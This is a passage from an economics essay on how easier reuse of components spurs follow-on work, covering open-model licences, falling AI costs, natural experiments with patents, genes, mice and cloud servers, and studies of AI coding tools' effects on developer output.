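Licences restrict some of the open models as well. The licence for Google's Gemma forbids certain uses, including sexually explicit content, and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the agreement. Developers often ignore such terms. Among 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, Laufer and colleagues found that 15 percent had different licences, and that most changes were from restrictive to permissive. Some of these changes may breach the parent's terms. That risk does little to slow a hobbyist, but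 a bank's lawyers can't rely on a permissive licence if the person who attached it had no right to do so. Licences on the original models may be getting stricter, since downloads have been shifting towards models whose licences include an acceptable-use policy.

A model costs far more to run than a library, and a company has to buy or rent more chips as it gains users. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion multiplications and additions for each word or word fragment it writes, or around 10 trillion for a 500-word answer. A library call often needs a few thousand, which an ordinary computer performs at negligible cost.

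### The falling price of a given ability

The comparison with software would be seriously weakened if AI models stayed expensive to run, but running costs have dropped very fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

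In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, did as well for 0.04 cents. Prices of other technologies fell far more slowly. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study, gives yearly declines of 1.84-fold for DNA sequencing, 1.51-fold for computing, 1.16-fold for lithium-ion batteries and 1.05-fold for electricity in American homes.

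The cost of an AI ability falls more slowly as the ability gets older. In the first quarter after a model reaches a new score, the cost of achieving that score drops by 66 percent, but two years later it drops by 32 percent a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company with a new ability can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop comes from shrinking profits rather than cheaper computing.

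The 13-fold figure is also uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reviews earlier estimates, which range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Companies may train models specifically for well-known benchmarks, and a good score doesn't guarantee useful work. The method also assumes that users always switch to the cheapest adequate model. Few do, so most save less than the estimate implies. Even so, these problems would have to be very large to bring the rate down to that of computing or batteries.

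The cost of training frontier models, by contrast, has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to separate Epoch research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Few organisations can afford to train a new base model, though last year's are within almost anybody's budget. This helps explain why derivatives cluster around a few model families, and it means the supply of new components depends on a small number of companies continuing to release them.

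The price trend supports the claim that AI will become a cheap component, but it is weaker evidence that free copying is the reason. Compression and open competition probably contributed to the price decline. So did better chips and training methods, and the model in Epoch's example is closed.

A price cut speeds up a model's adoption more when the model accounts for a larger share of a task's cost. Suppose an insurer pays $1 for a model to assess a claim and $5 for an employee to check the result. After a 13-fold price cut the model costs 8 cents, but the total falls only from $6 to $5.08. If the model costs $100 because it has to read thousands of pages, the same cut takes the total from $105 to about $13, and work that nobody would have paid for becomes affordable.

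## Natural experiments in which reuse became easier

Counts of patents, libraries and AI models show that people constantly recombine existing parts, but not whether they do so more when parts become easier to get. To find out, economists have looked for events that opened some components to everyone and left similar ones as they were.

Suppose a court orders a company to share its patents. Other inventors cite those patents 130 times in the next five years, up from 100 in the five years before. Citations to similar patents owned by other companies rise from 100 to 110. The estimated effect of the order is an 18 percent increase in citations (130 divided by 110). This assumes that without the order, citations to the shared patents would have risen as much as the others did. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the order, and most doubts about these studies concern this assumption.

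### Patents and gene sequences

In 1956 the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, settled an antitrust lawsuit that accused it of shutting rivals out of the telephone equipment market. Bell kept its monopoly but had to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared citations to these patents with citations to matched patents from other companies.

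Citations to Bell's patents by other companies rose 17 percent, or about 1,000, in the first five years, according to the economists' VoxEU summary, *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. The extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's dollars, by a rough calculation.

But innovation did not increase in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. The likely reason is that Bell still ran the network and made its own equipment, so a start-up that used the free components to build a better switchboard had few customers.

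In a thesis version of the study, Fackler dates the rise in citations from 1955, the year before the decree, which casts some doubt on the decree as the cause. Companies may have expected the settlement, or the two groups of patents may already have been diverging for some other reason. Citations also measure reuse imperfectly. Once a licence is free, a company has less reason to hide that it built on Bell's work, so part of the increase could reflect more honest citing rather than more reuse.

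The sequencing of the human genome was a natural experiment in which the component was pure information. The public Human Genome Project put its gene sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company that began sequencing in 1999, published a draft in 2001 and then claimed contractual rights over the genes that only it had sequenced. Academics could use Celera's data free for non-commercial research, but anyone developing a product had to negotiate a licence.

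Drug companies paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for the data because they didn't want to wait for the public project, which was due to sequence the same genes by 2003. Craig Venter, who led Celera, said the companies signed up "knowing damn well the data was going to be in the public domain".

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how the company Celera's intellectual property rights over genes affected later research. Celera held rights over 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes. Those genes averaged 1.2 scientific papers each from 2001 to 2009, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

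These gaps overstate the effect, because the public project had first targeted genes with known medical importance, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease. When Williams controlled for how much scientists had published about each gene before its sequencing, the reduction was about 20 to 30 percent.

Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that publications about a gene rose in the first year after Celera's rights ended and stayed higher. If researchers had merely been holding back finished papers, the rise would have been temporary.

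The most convincing comparison is among Celera's own genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which genes it sequenced first. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year. But the genes that became public in 2003 remained less likely to have a known link to a trait or disease, and several of the yearly differences up to 2008 were statistically significant. Williams could not reject the hypothesis that one more year of rights led to the loss of one full year of research. The data may be consistent with a somewhat smaller loss, but this is the most direct evidence in these studies of how much time was lost.

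A company with a promising use for a gene should in principle have been able to agree on terms with Celera, but companies often negotiate licences only after paying for the research, when they are in a weak position to bargain. In chemicals and pharmaceuticals, they agreed only 23 percent of licences before the research. Without Celera's rights, though, free data might have arrived later. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 and moved its target to 2003 after Celera entered the race. Williams's estimates take Celera's entry as given.

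But a later study, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019), found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on follow-on innovation. Sampat and Williams matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. They used two methods to deal with the bias in a simple comparison, which would have favoured patents because patented genes had already looked more valuable before they were patented.

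The two results can both be right. Celera's contract bound everyone who looked at its data, whereas a patented sequence is public, and its owner has to find and pursue people who use it without permission. Many researchers may have ignored the patents. If so, a restriction matters most when it controls access to the component. For software, this suggests that keeping source code secret is a greater obstacle to reuse than an unenforced patent.

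### Engineered mice and new researchers

Scientists alter the genes of mice to study human diseases. In the 1990s DuPont, the chemical company, controlled the patents on two methods for doing this. One, called Onco, inserts genes that make a mouse prone to cancer and other diseases. The other, Cre-lox, can switch off a gene in a single organ. DuPont's licence required yearly progress reports, limited the sharing of mice between laboratories, and gave the company a share of the revenue from anything commercial that came out of the research.

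In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to drop these terms for academic researchers, who could then get the mice with a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). Nothing changed for knock-out mice, in which scientists delete a gene. The University of Utah had a patent on that method but had never enforced it.

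Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used this difference to study 2,171 mice, 130 of which the agreements covered. Researchers who used one of these mice usually cited the paper that first described it. Starting two years after the agreements, to allow time for new research to reach print, citations to the papers on the 130 mice rose 30 percent relative to papers on the other mice. The increase was 22 percent over the next three years and 43 percent after that.

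The effect was larger for Cre-lox mice (47 percent) than for Onco mice (27 percent). This makes sense because the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, had already been distributing Onco mice in defiance of DuPont, while no open supplier had offered Cre-lox mice.

Most of the extra research came from newcomers. Citations from senior scientists who had never cited a particular mouse rose 38 percent, while those from scientists who had already cited it rose 13 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newcomers also took the research in different directions. Papers that cite an older mouse usually add fewer new keywords each year, but for Cre-lox and Onco mice the number of new keywords increased after the agreements. AI developers, by contrast, seem to alter a popular model in similar ways.

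Some of this research may have replaced other research. If a laboratory dropped a knock-out project to start one with Cre-lox mice, citations to Cre-lox mice rose but the total amount of research did not. The Cre-lox estimate also rests on only 28 mice. But Murray and colleagues found that before the agreements, citations to the affected mice followed much the same pattern as those to knock-out mice, which makes a pre-existing difference in trend less likely as an explanation.

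The usual argument for restrictions is that people won't create new components if others can use them freely. In the published version of the study, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is reassuring about university scientists, who gain reputation when others use their work, but it is weak evidence about companies that need to recover their costs.

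### Cheap servers, open code and start-ups

The digital cases are about new companies rather than citations. Before 2006, the founders of an online company had to buy enough servers for the customers they hoped to have, even though the company would probably fail. Amazon began renting out storage in the spring of 2006 and computing power that autumn, in small amounts that could grow with demand.

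Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, explain why this should lead investors to fund riskier ideas. Suppose it costs $4 million to test whether a start-up's idea works, and a start-up that passes is worth $30 million to investors before they put in more money. Investors break even if the chance of passing is 4 in 30, or about 13 percent. If rented servers cut the cost of the test to $2 million, investors break even at about 7 percent, so ideas with a chance of between 7 and 13 percent become worth funding.

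Ewens and colleagues then compared first funding rounds between 2002 and 2010 in 26 industry segments. They expected eight of these, such as software, retail and media, to benefit from the cloud because their companies worked mainly online. The others included medicines, semiconductors and energy. After 2006, first rounds in the eight segments were 15 to 27 percent smaller than if they had followed the trend in the others.

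The number of companies receiving a first round rose from about 375 a year to more than 700 in the online segments, and from 350 to about 450 in the others. If the online segments had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have reached about 480 a year. The cloud could therefore account for an increase of about 45 percent over that level.

Many of the additional companies were long shots and more likely to fail, but those that raised a second round rose in value 15 to 20 percent more between rounds than comparable companies in other segments. Investors also joined fewer boards, probably because they had too many companies to supervise closely.

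The cloud mostly postponed startups' spending. By the third year after their first funding, surviving companies in the online segments had raised as much as those in other segments. Dropbox, the file-storage company, used Amazon's servers until 2015 and then moved to its own, which were cheaper at its size. The cloud did lower the cost of finding out whether an idea worked, which is the cost that limits growth in Weitzman's model.

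The main threat to the result is that something else may have helped online companies at the same time. Ewens and colleagues found that the result did not change materially when they left out companies connected with smartphone apps, or when they left out 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis for venture capital. They also reran the analysis as if the change had come a year earlier or later, and the effects became insignificant. Free programming tools are harder to rule out. Google searches for open-source software were fairly steady over the period, but they accept that such tools may also have made it cheaper to start a company.

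Evidence on open-source software itself comes from comparing countries. In *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship*, Wright, Nagle and Greenstein (2023) measured participation on GitHub, the website where many open-source developers share and edit code. An increase in a country's participation led to more new technology companies there the following year. Wright and colleagues took company data from Crunchbase and financing data from Preqin, both commercial databases. In the working-paper version, they estimated that a 1 percent increase in participation raised the number of financing deals by 0.6 percent, the value of financing by 0.97 percent and the number of technology acquisitions by 0.3 percent.

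A growing technology industry would raise both GitHub activity and the number of new companies, so a correlation between the two would not show that one caused the other. Wright and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that change GitHub participation but affect new companies only through that participation. That assumption is hard to guarantee because a country's GitHub activity is closely related to its universities, broadband and wages. In the published paper, they write that the data cannot reject a causal interpretation, which is a weaker claim than proof of causation.

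It is also unclear how much of this comes from copying. Anyone in any country can download the same code, so free code alone can't explain why one country gains more than another. The gains more likely come from skills people learn by contributing, or from the reputation contributors earn with investors and employers.

A decision by IBM fits the claim more closely. In the mid-2000s the company announced that it would not assert its patents against open-source developers, and it created a shared pool of patents for them. *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy* found that this led start-ups to introduce more open-source products, especially in markets where new products build heavily on earlier ones. The code was already free to copy, but IBM's decision reduced the risk of a lawsuit. IBM chose when to act, though, and may have acted because it expected open-source products to grow anyway.

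Releases of open-weight AI models resemble these events but are difficult to study in this way, because everyone gets the model on the same day, leaving no obvious group without it. Competitors also often release something comparable within months, and many developers could already rent a similar model. A change of licence on an existing model would be a better test, because the model stays the same, as Bell's patents did. Researchers could compare what people build from it with what they build from similar models whose licences did not change.

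### How much more, and how much sooner

The Celera result must be restated as the effect of removing rights before it can be compared with the others. If rights reduce research by 20 to 30 percent, removing them raises it by about 25 to 43 percent.

| Event | What the study counted | Effect of easier reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Bell's patents become free, 1956 | Citations by other companies | 17% more |
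| Celera's rights end, 2002–03 | Research on the genes and diagnostic tests | 25–43% more |
| Patent office refuses a gene patent | Later research and investment | About zero |
| Mouse agreements, 1998–99 | Citations to the original papers | 30% more |
| Amazon's cloud opens, 2006 | Start-ups getting a first round of funding | About 45% more |

The GitHub estimates don't fit in the table because they give the effect of a 1 percent change in participation, not of a single event.

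The cloud figure is the largest, but it doesn't show that digital components have stronger effects. A citation takes almost no money or effort, while a funded start-up takes several people and a lot of money, and most start-ups fail. Amazon rented out physical machines rather than opening a component to copying, and the price fell because many customers could share the machines.

The figures probably overstate what would happen if the owner of an ordinary component opened it, because the components people fight to open are those that many others want to use. Scientists had campaigned for years against DuPont's terms, and the US government went to court over Bell.

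All these studies mainly measure the volume of follow-on work, which can sometimes be converted into time. If a field produces follow-on inventions at a steady rate, 17 percent more each year means that six years of work takes a little over five. But the conversion works only if people would otherwise have made the extra inventions later. Murray and colleagues argue that scientists put off by DuPont's terms worked on other projects instead of waiting for the terms to change. If nobody would otherwise have started a project, there is no later date to compare with.

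Some time savings are clearer. Making a new line of engineered mice took at least 18 months, so a laboratory that could use an existing line instead of making its own could start that much sooner. An online company could start sooner by renting a server instead of raising the money to buy one. But we can't tell from these savings how soon anyone used the results. Diagnostic tests are the closest to a finished product, but Williams recorded whether a laboratory offered a test, not how many patients took it.

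Easier reuse has also led to more follow-on work outside software, including work with physical goods. A supplier has to feed and ship mice, and a manufacturer that used Bell's patents still had to build the device. Mice are like software in one useful way, since a laboratory with a breeding pair can produce more. But research increased about as much after the mouse agreements as it did after Celera's gene sequences became public, and a gene sequence is as easy to copy as a program.

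Bell's patents, the genes and the mice each had an owner who could charge a fee, demand a negotiation or threaten a lawsuit. Removing that obstacle led to more follow-on work, whether or not the component was cheap to copy. An open-source library is free of the obstacle from the day of its release, whereas it took a lawsuit to open Bell's patents.

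## Experiments and records from software developers

Each event in the natural experiments opened one component or service. AI coding tools, which programmers began adopting in 2022, made almost any kind of code easier to write and combine. If the difficulty of that work was holding software back, programmers should now be releasing much more software, and people should be using more of it. Researchers can check this closely because most programmers keep their code in a system that records the date and author of every change.

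The log records each stage of the work. A developer edits lines of code and saves related changes together as a commit. When a feature is ready, the developer opens a pull request to ask others to review the commits and merge them into the project. Every so often, the project publishes a release, a numbered version that people can install. A volunteer who adds a dark mode to a note-taking app might change 200 lines in six files, save four commits and open one pull request, which becomes a small part of the next release.

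The tools came in three generations. GitHub's Copilot, launched in June 2022, was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines as a programmer typed. In early 2025 companies began selling agents, which take a description of a task, edit the files, run tests and fix their own mistakes while the developer watches. Since May 2025 developers have also been able to give a task to an agent that works unattended and produces a finished pull request.

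### Adopters and their matches from a year earlier

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted these tools. They combined GitHub's public logs with confidential Copilot records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Other tools also leave traces. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, reads an instruction file called CLAUDE.md, so a developer's first change to such a file gives an approximate adoption date.

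For most tools, they matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same calendar date one year earlier and had never adopted any of the tools. When several developers qualified, they chose the one with the most similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks. They drew matches from the previous year because a developer from the same year might have been using AI privately. They required a pull request because people tend to try new tools when they are busy, so comparing a busy adopter with an idle developer would overstate a tool's effect.

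Demirer and colleagues then measured each person against their own average for those 11 weeks. Suppose an adopter goes from four commits a week to nine, a rise of 125 percent, while the match goes from four to five, a rise of 25 percent. The estimated effect is the difference, 100 percent. They prefer the estimates for weeks 21 to 30, because the first weeks include a burst of experimentation that soon fades.

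| Tool | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +51% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Supervised agents | +741% | +187% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Unattended agents | +658% | +52% | +34% | +72% | +14% | none |

"Projects" means the number of different projects a developer contributes to in a week. Unattended agents can't publish releases, so they have no figure in the last column. Adding the gains from the three generations gives the study's cumulative totals of about 180 percent in commits, 50 percent in projects and 30 percent in releases. No single group of developers achieved these totals, since the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025.

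Some of the increase in lines of code may be padding, because agents tend to write longer code than people do. Demirer and colleagues accept this for lines and files, but note that wordiness doesn't affect counts of pull requests or releases. The gains from autocomplete also shrink between lines of code and releases, even though the developer approves each suggestion.

### How far to trust the release figures

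Developers may well adopt an agent in the same week they start an ambitious project, when they would have written more code anyway. To see how much this could bias the results, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. Docker's adopters made 23 percent more commits in weeks 21 to 30. Even if that whole rise were due to bias, supervised agents would still have raised commits by about 86 percent.

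The same check gives weaker support for the gain in releases. Docker's adopters published 12 percent more releases, which is more than the gain from autocomplete and over half the gain from supervised agents. Docker may help people publish software, in which case the comparison is too strict. But the 30 percent gain in releases is still much less certain than the 180 percent gain in commits. It also varies by tool. Adopters of Claude Code published 29 percent more releases, while supervised use of OpenAI's Codex had no measurable effect.

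Calculating a percentage change in releases requires earlier releases to compare with, and only about 12 percent of the agent adopters had published any in the 11 weeks before adoption. The release figures therefore omit people who published their first program with an agent's help. Demirer and colleagues also leave out tools such as Replit and Lovable, which mainly serve people who aren't programmers. If easier coding lets many more people experiment, the effect should be largest among the people left out.

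The averages give every developer equal weight, so they overstate the total gain. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but their combined commits rise only 11 percent. In the real data, supervised agents raised commits by only 12 percent among the tenth of developers who had been most active, and had no detectable effect on their releases.

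Still, merged pull requests and new public projects across GitHub have both risen above their earlier trends since around early 2025, with the larger rise in pull requests. By early 2026, more than 5 percent of all public commits carried Claude Code's signature. This understates the use of AI, because many developers commit AI-written code under their own names. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written Python in 30 million commits, and estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States.

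These figures go out of date quickly. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits was fairly stable through the summer of 2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, that November. People who adopted autocomplete in 2022 used a tool that ran on the same model throughout and saw no such rise, so better models probably explain more of the growth than practice does.

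### The bottleneck calculation

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of a production chain. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with the developer's own work, such as checking the code and deciding what belongs together. AI multiplies that output, but the developer's work stays the same.

Suppose the incoming material rises by a factor $A$. Let $\theta$ be its weight, meaning that 1 percent more of it raises the stage's output by $\theta$ percent, and let $\sigma$ be the elasticity of substitution between it and the developer's work. The stage's output then rises by the factor

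$$\left[\theta A^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

In an invented example, writing code and reviewing it are two equally weighted stages, so $\theta=0.5$. The study's estimated elasticity of 0.25 gives $\rho=-3$. Doubling the code gives $0.5\times\frac18+0.5=0.5625$, and raising that to the power $-\frac13$ gives 1.21, so final output rises by about 21 percent. If code becomes unlimited, the first term vanishes and the result is $0.5^{-1/3}$, or 1.26, so extra code can raise output by at most about 26 percent.

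The elasticity matters far more for large gains than for small ones, as the same example shows with other values.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output gain if code doubles | Output gain if code is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | no limit |

The last three rows would be hard to tell apart in a study of a tool that only doubled the code. But autocomplete more than tripled the number of lines and affects only the writing stage, so Demirer and colleagues used it to estimate both $\theta$ and $\sigma$. The best fit was $\theta=0.75$ and $\sigma=0.25$. With those values, the model implies gains of 54, 30, 19, 13 and 9 percent from files through to releases. The measured gains were 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10 percent, a close match for a model with only two adjustable numbers.

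In the same model, unlimited code gives about 9.4 percent more releases, compared with 9.1 percent for the tripling that autocomplete achieved. The first generation of tools had therefore already delivered nearly all of the possible gain from writing more code. This is a version of Weitzman's limit on processing ideas, with reviewers in place of research laboratories. GitLab, which sells tools for the later stages of software development, surveyed 1,528 software professionals, and 85 percent said AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it, according to the trade publication IT Brew.

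Agents have exceeded this limit because they also help later in the chain. A supervised agent can summarise changes for a reviewer, and an unattended one produces the whole pull request. If the model includes only supervised agents' help with writing lines of code, it accounts for only about a third of the gain they brought in files, commits and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as agents take over more of the chain.

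The weakest assumption is that developers' effort at each later stage is fixed. Suppose a developer works 20 hours a week and each feature takes an hour to write and an hour to review, so the developer finishes ten a week. If an agent halves the writing time but the developer still reviews for ten hours, output stays at ten. If the developer moves the saved time into reviewing, each feature takes an hour and a half and output rises to 13. If writing took no time, the developer could finish 20. The measured gains include whatever time people had moved within 30 weeks of adoption, but teams may take longer to reorganise. The elasticity of 0.25 may therefore partly reflect slow adjustment, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive.

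### New apps without new users

A release on GitHub may have no users at all, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces.

| Marketplace | New apps per month before | New apps per month in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 |
| Google Play Store | 42,000 (January 2025), after years of decline | about 60,000 |
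| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 |
| SourceForge | a few hundred | no acceleration |

The timing of growth in Apple's store fits the arrival of agents well. Growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before agents, perhaps because extensions are simple enough for autocomplete to have helped. SourceForge hosts mainly desktop software, and its developers probably use AI less.

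For the first three marketplaces, they also added up the use each month's new apps got in their first three months. They counted ratings for Apple, which doesn't publish downloads, and installations for the other two. Between 2024 and 2025, total use was roughly flat for Apple and Google and continued to fall for Chrome. Meanwhile, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten users rose from 18 to 31 percent.

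One reading is that the extra apps aren't very good. After publishing an app, somebody still has to test it, polish it and adapt it to what customers want, and easier coding may draw in people who never do this. The other reading is that the apps are as good as before, but people have no more attention to give them. Search rankings and recommendations show a limited number of apps, so each gets a smaller audience when more compete. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which is right. Better agents could fix the problem if it is poor quality, but would only make it worse if it is a shortage of attention.

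People could benefit without total app use changing if they swapped a popular app for a new one that suited them better. Demirer and colleagues rule this out because the share of apps with tiny audiences rose. But the number of apps that find an audience can grow even as their share falls. If 14 percent of Apple's new apps still reached ten ratings in April 2026, that would be about 14,000 apps that month, compared with 6,000 to 10,500 a month when the share was 21 percent. Some people may well have found an app that suits them better, although ten ratings is a low bar.

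The evidence also covers barely a year of agent use. Apps take time to find users, and developers take time to learn from those users, so it is too early to distinguish a slow response from no response.

### Trials of autocomplete and early agents

A randomised trial assigns a tool by chance, which avoids the bias that arises when developers choose whether to adopt it. In an early trial of Copilot by Peng and colleagues, programmers finished a task 56 percent faster with the tool, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026).

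*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed larger trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, each of which gave an AI autocomplete tool to a random subset of its programmers. Across 4,867 developers, the tool increased completed tasks by 26 percent. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers were more likely to use the tool and gained more from it, and that the companies designed and ran the experiments themselves.

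Demirer and colleagues treat this result as support for their matching method, which found that the same tool increased commits by 36 percent. The support is weak because the range is wide enough to also fit their 11 percent gain in pull requests, and because Demirer and Musolff worked on both studies.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, ran the best-known trial. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers who had contributed for years to large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* reports that most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Surprisingly, tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI.

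The developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. People who report how much time AI saves them can therefore be wrong even about whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

### What happened when METR tried again

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who brought more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that this time AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones. Both uncertainty ranges include zero, and the range for the returning developers runs from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower.

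Becker and colleagues consider even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

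An invented example shows how this hides the benefit. A developer has ten tasks that take ten hours each by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25 percent overall. If the developer holds back three of the tasks that AI would halve, the saving on the remaining seven is only 14 percent. Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so nobody could say exactly how long a task had taken.

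Becker and colleagues therefore think that the true gain was probably larger than the measured one, but that their data are very weak evidence of its size. An independent reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, is consistent with that view. It estimates that AI saved 6 percent of the time over all tasks, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected to do much faster with it, which are the kind that people held back.

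Comparing two AI models avoids the problem, because nobody has to work without one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. Participants were randomly assigned to work with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a single task with an obvious score, so the gain on ordinary work is probably smaller. But the result suggests that a slowdown measured with the tools of early 2025 is a poor guide to the present.

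### Reconciling the records with the trials

Supervised agents more than doubled commits in the matched records, but AI slowed people down in METR's first trial. The two studies covered different people at different times and measured different things.

METR chose developers who already knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain than a newcomer, who can ask an agent where in the code something happens. The matched records contain many occasional contributors. Commits rose by 217 percent among the least active quarter, but by only 12 percent among the most active tenth, who are probably more like METR's developers. The agents had also improved by the second half of 2025, when many of the people in the matched records adopted them.

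The trial measured hours per task, while the records measure output per week. If an agent makes programming more enjoyable, someone may spend two more evenings a week on it and make more commits, even if each one takes as long as before. That would still produce more software, but GitHub's logs don't record hours, so they can't show whether commits rose because people worked faster or because they worked longer.

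Trials can also miss gains, because they usually measure tasks that people already intended to do, while the argument for recombination is mostly about things nobody would otherwise have tried. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value people produced with AI rather than how much time they saved, because the two can differ. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken too long to be worth making. Counting all the hours it would have taken without AI as time saved would exaggerate the dashboard's value, and leaving it out would ignore that value.

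The choice of measure affects the results throughout this field. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, with a typical study using five. They conclude that the tools can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't yet allow a simple, general answer.

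The trials deserve more weight on what causes a change in speed, but they are small and cover only a few kinds of work. The matched records are much better evidence about how the gains shrink between code and release, because no trial has followed its tasks that far. Bias in who adopts could produce that pattern by itself only if it differed a great deal from stage to stage, although the Docker result shows that it could account for much of the small gain at release.

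### Software that stays inside companies

A bank's payment system or a factory's scheduling program rarely appears on public GitHub or in an app store. GitHub gave Demirer and colleagues internal data on unattended agents for November 2025, which let them check in one case how much they were missing. Their method, which relied on public data, had found only 24 percent of the users. The rest used the agent solely in private projects. Among the users it did find, 73 percent of use was public, so the estimates probably describe those people well but provide little information about the others.

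The shortage of attention might affect company software less. If an insurer writes a tool for its own claims department, the users are already there and their manager can tell them to use it. But a company may have stricter security and legal compliance rules than a hobbyist who publishes an app, which would lengthen the later stages.

Connecting the parts is also harder in large organisations. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a benchmark on which AI agents still struggled to configure and connect the many components of business systems. It also describes a physicist who supervised an agent writing scientific software and caught a physically invalid calculation, although the program had passed its numerical tests. Catching such errors requires knowledge of the subject, even when AI makes the code easier to produce.

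There is little direct evidence from inside companies. Besides the autocomplete trials, *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) lists a study of 96 Google engineers in which those with AI were about 21 percent faster, though the result became less statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other factors.

In the most recent case, a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. It used internal performance data, staffing records, surveys and about 15 interviews. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The team found no obvious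 bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

That looks very different from a chain in which unlimited code raises releases by 9 percent. Anthropic has advantages that most software makers lack. Its researchers can score a new model on a benchmark within hours or days, it has a huge amount of computing power, and its staff are the first to use its newest models. Google was in a similar position with its search engine, on which it could run thousands of experiments because finding out whether a change worked was cheap.

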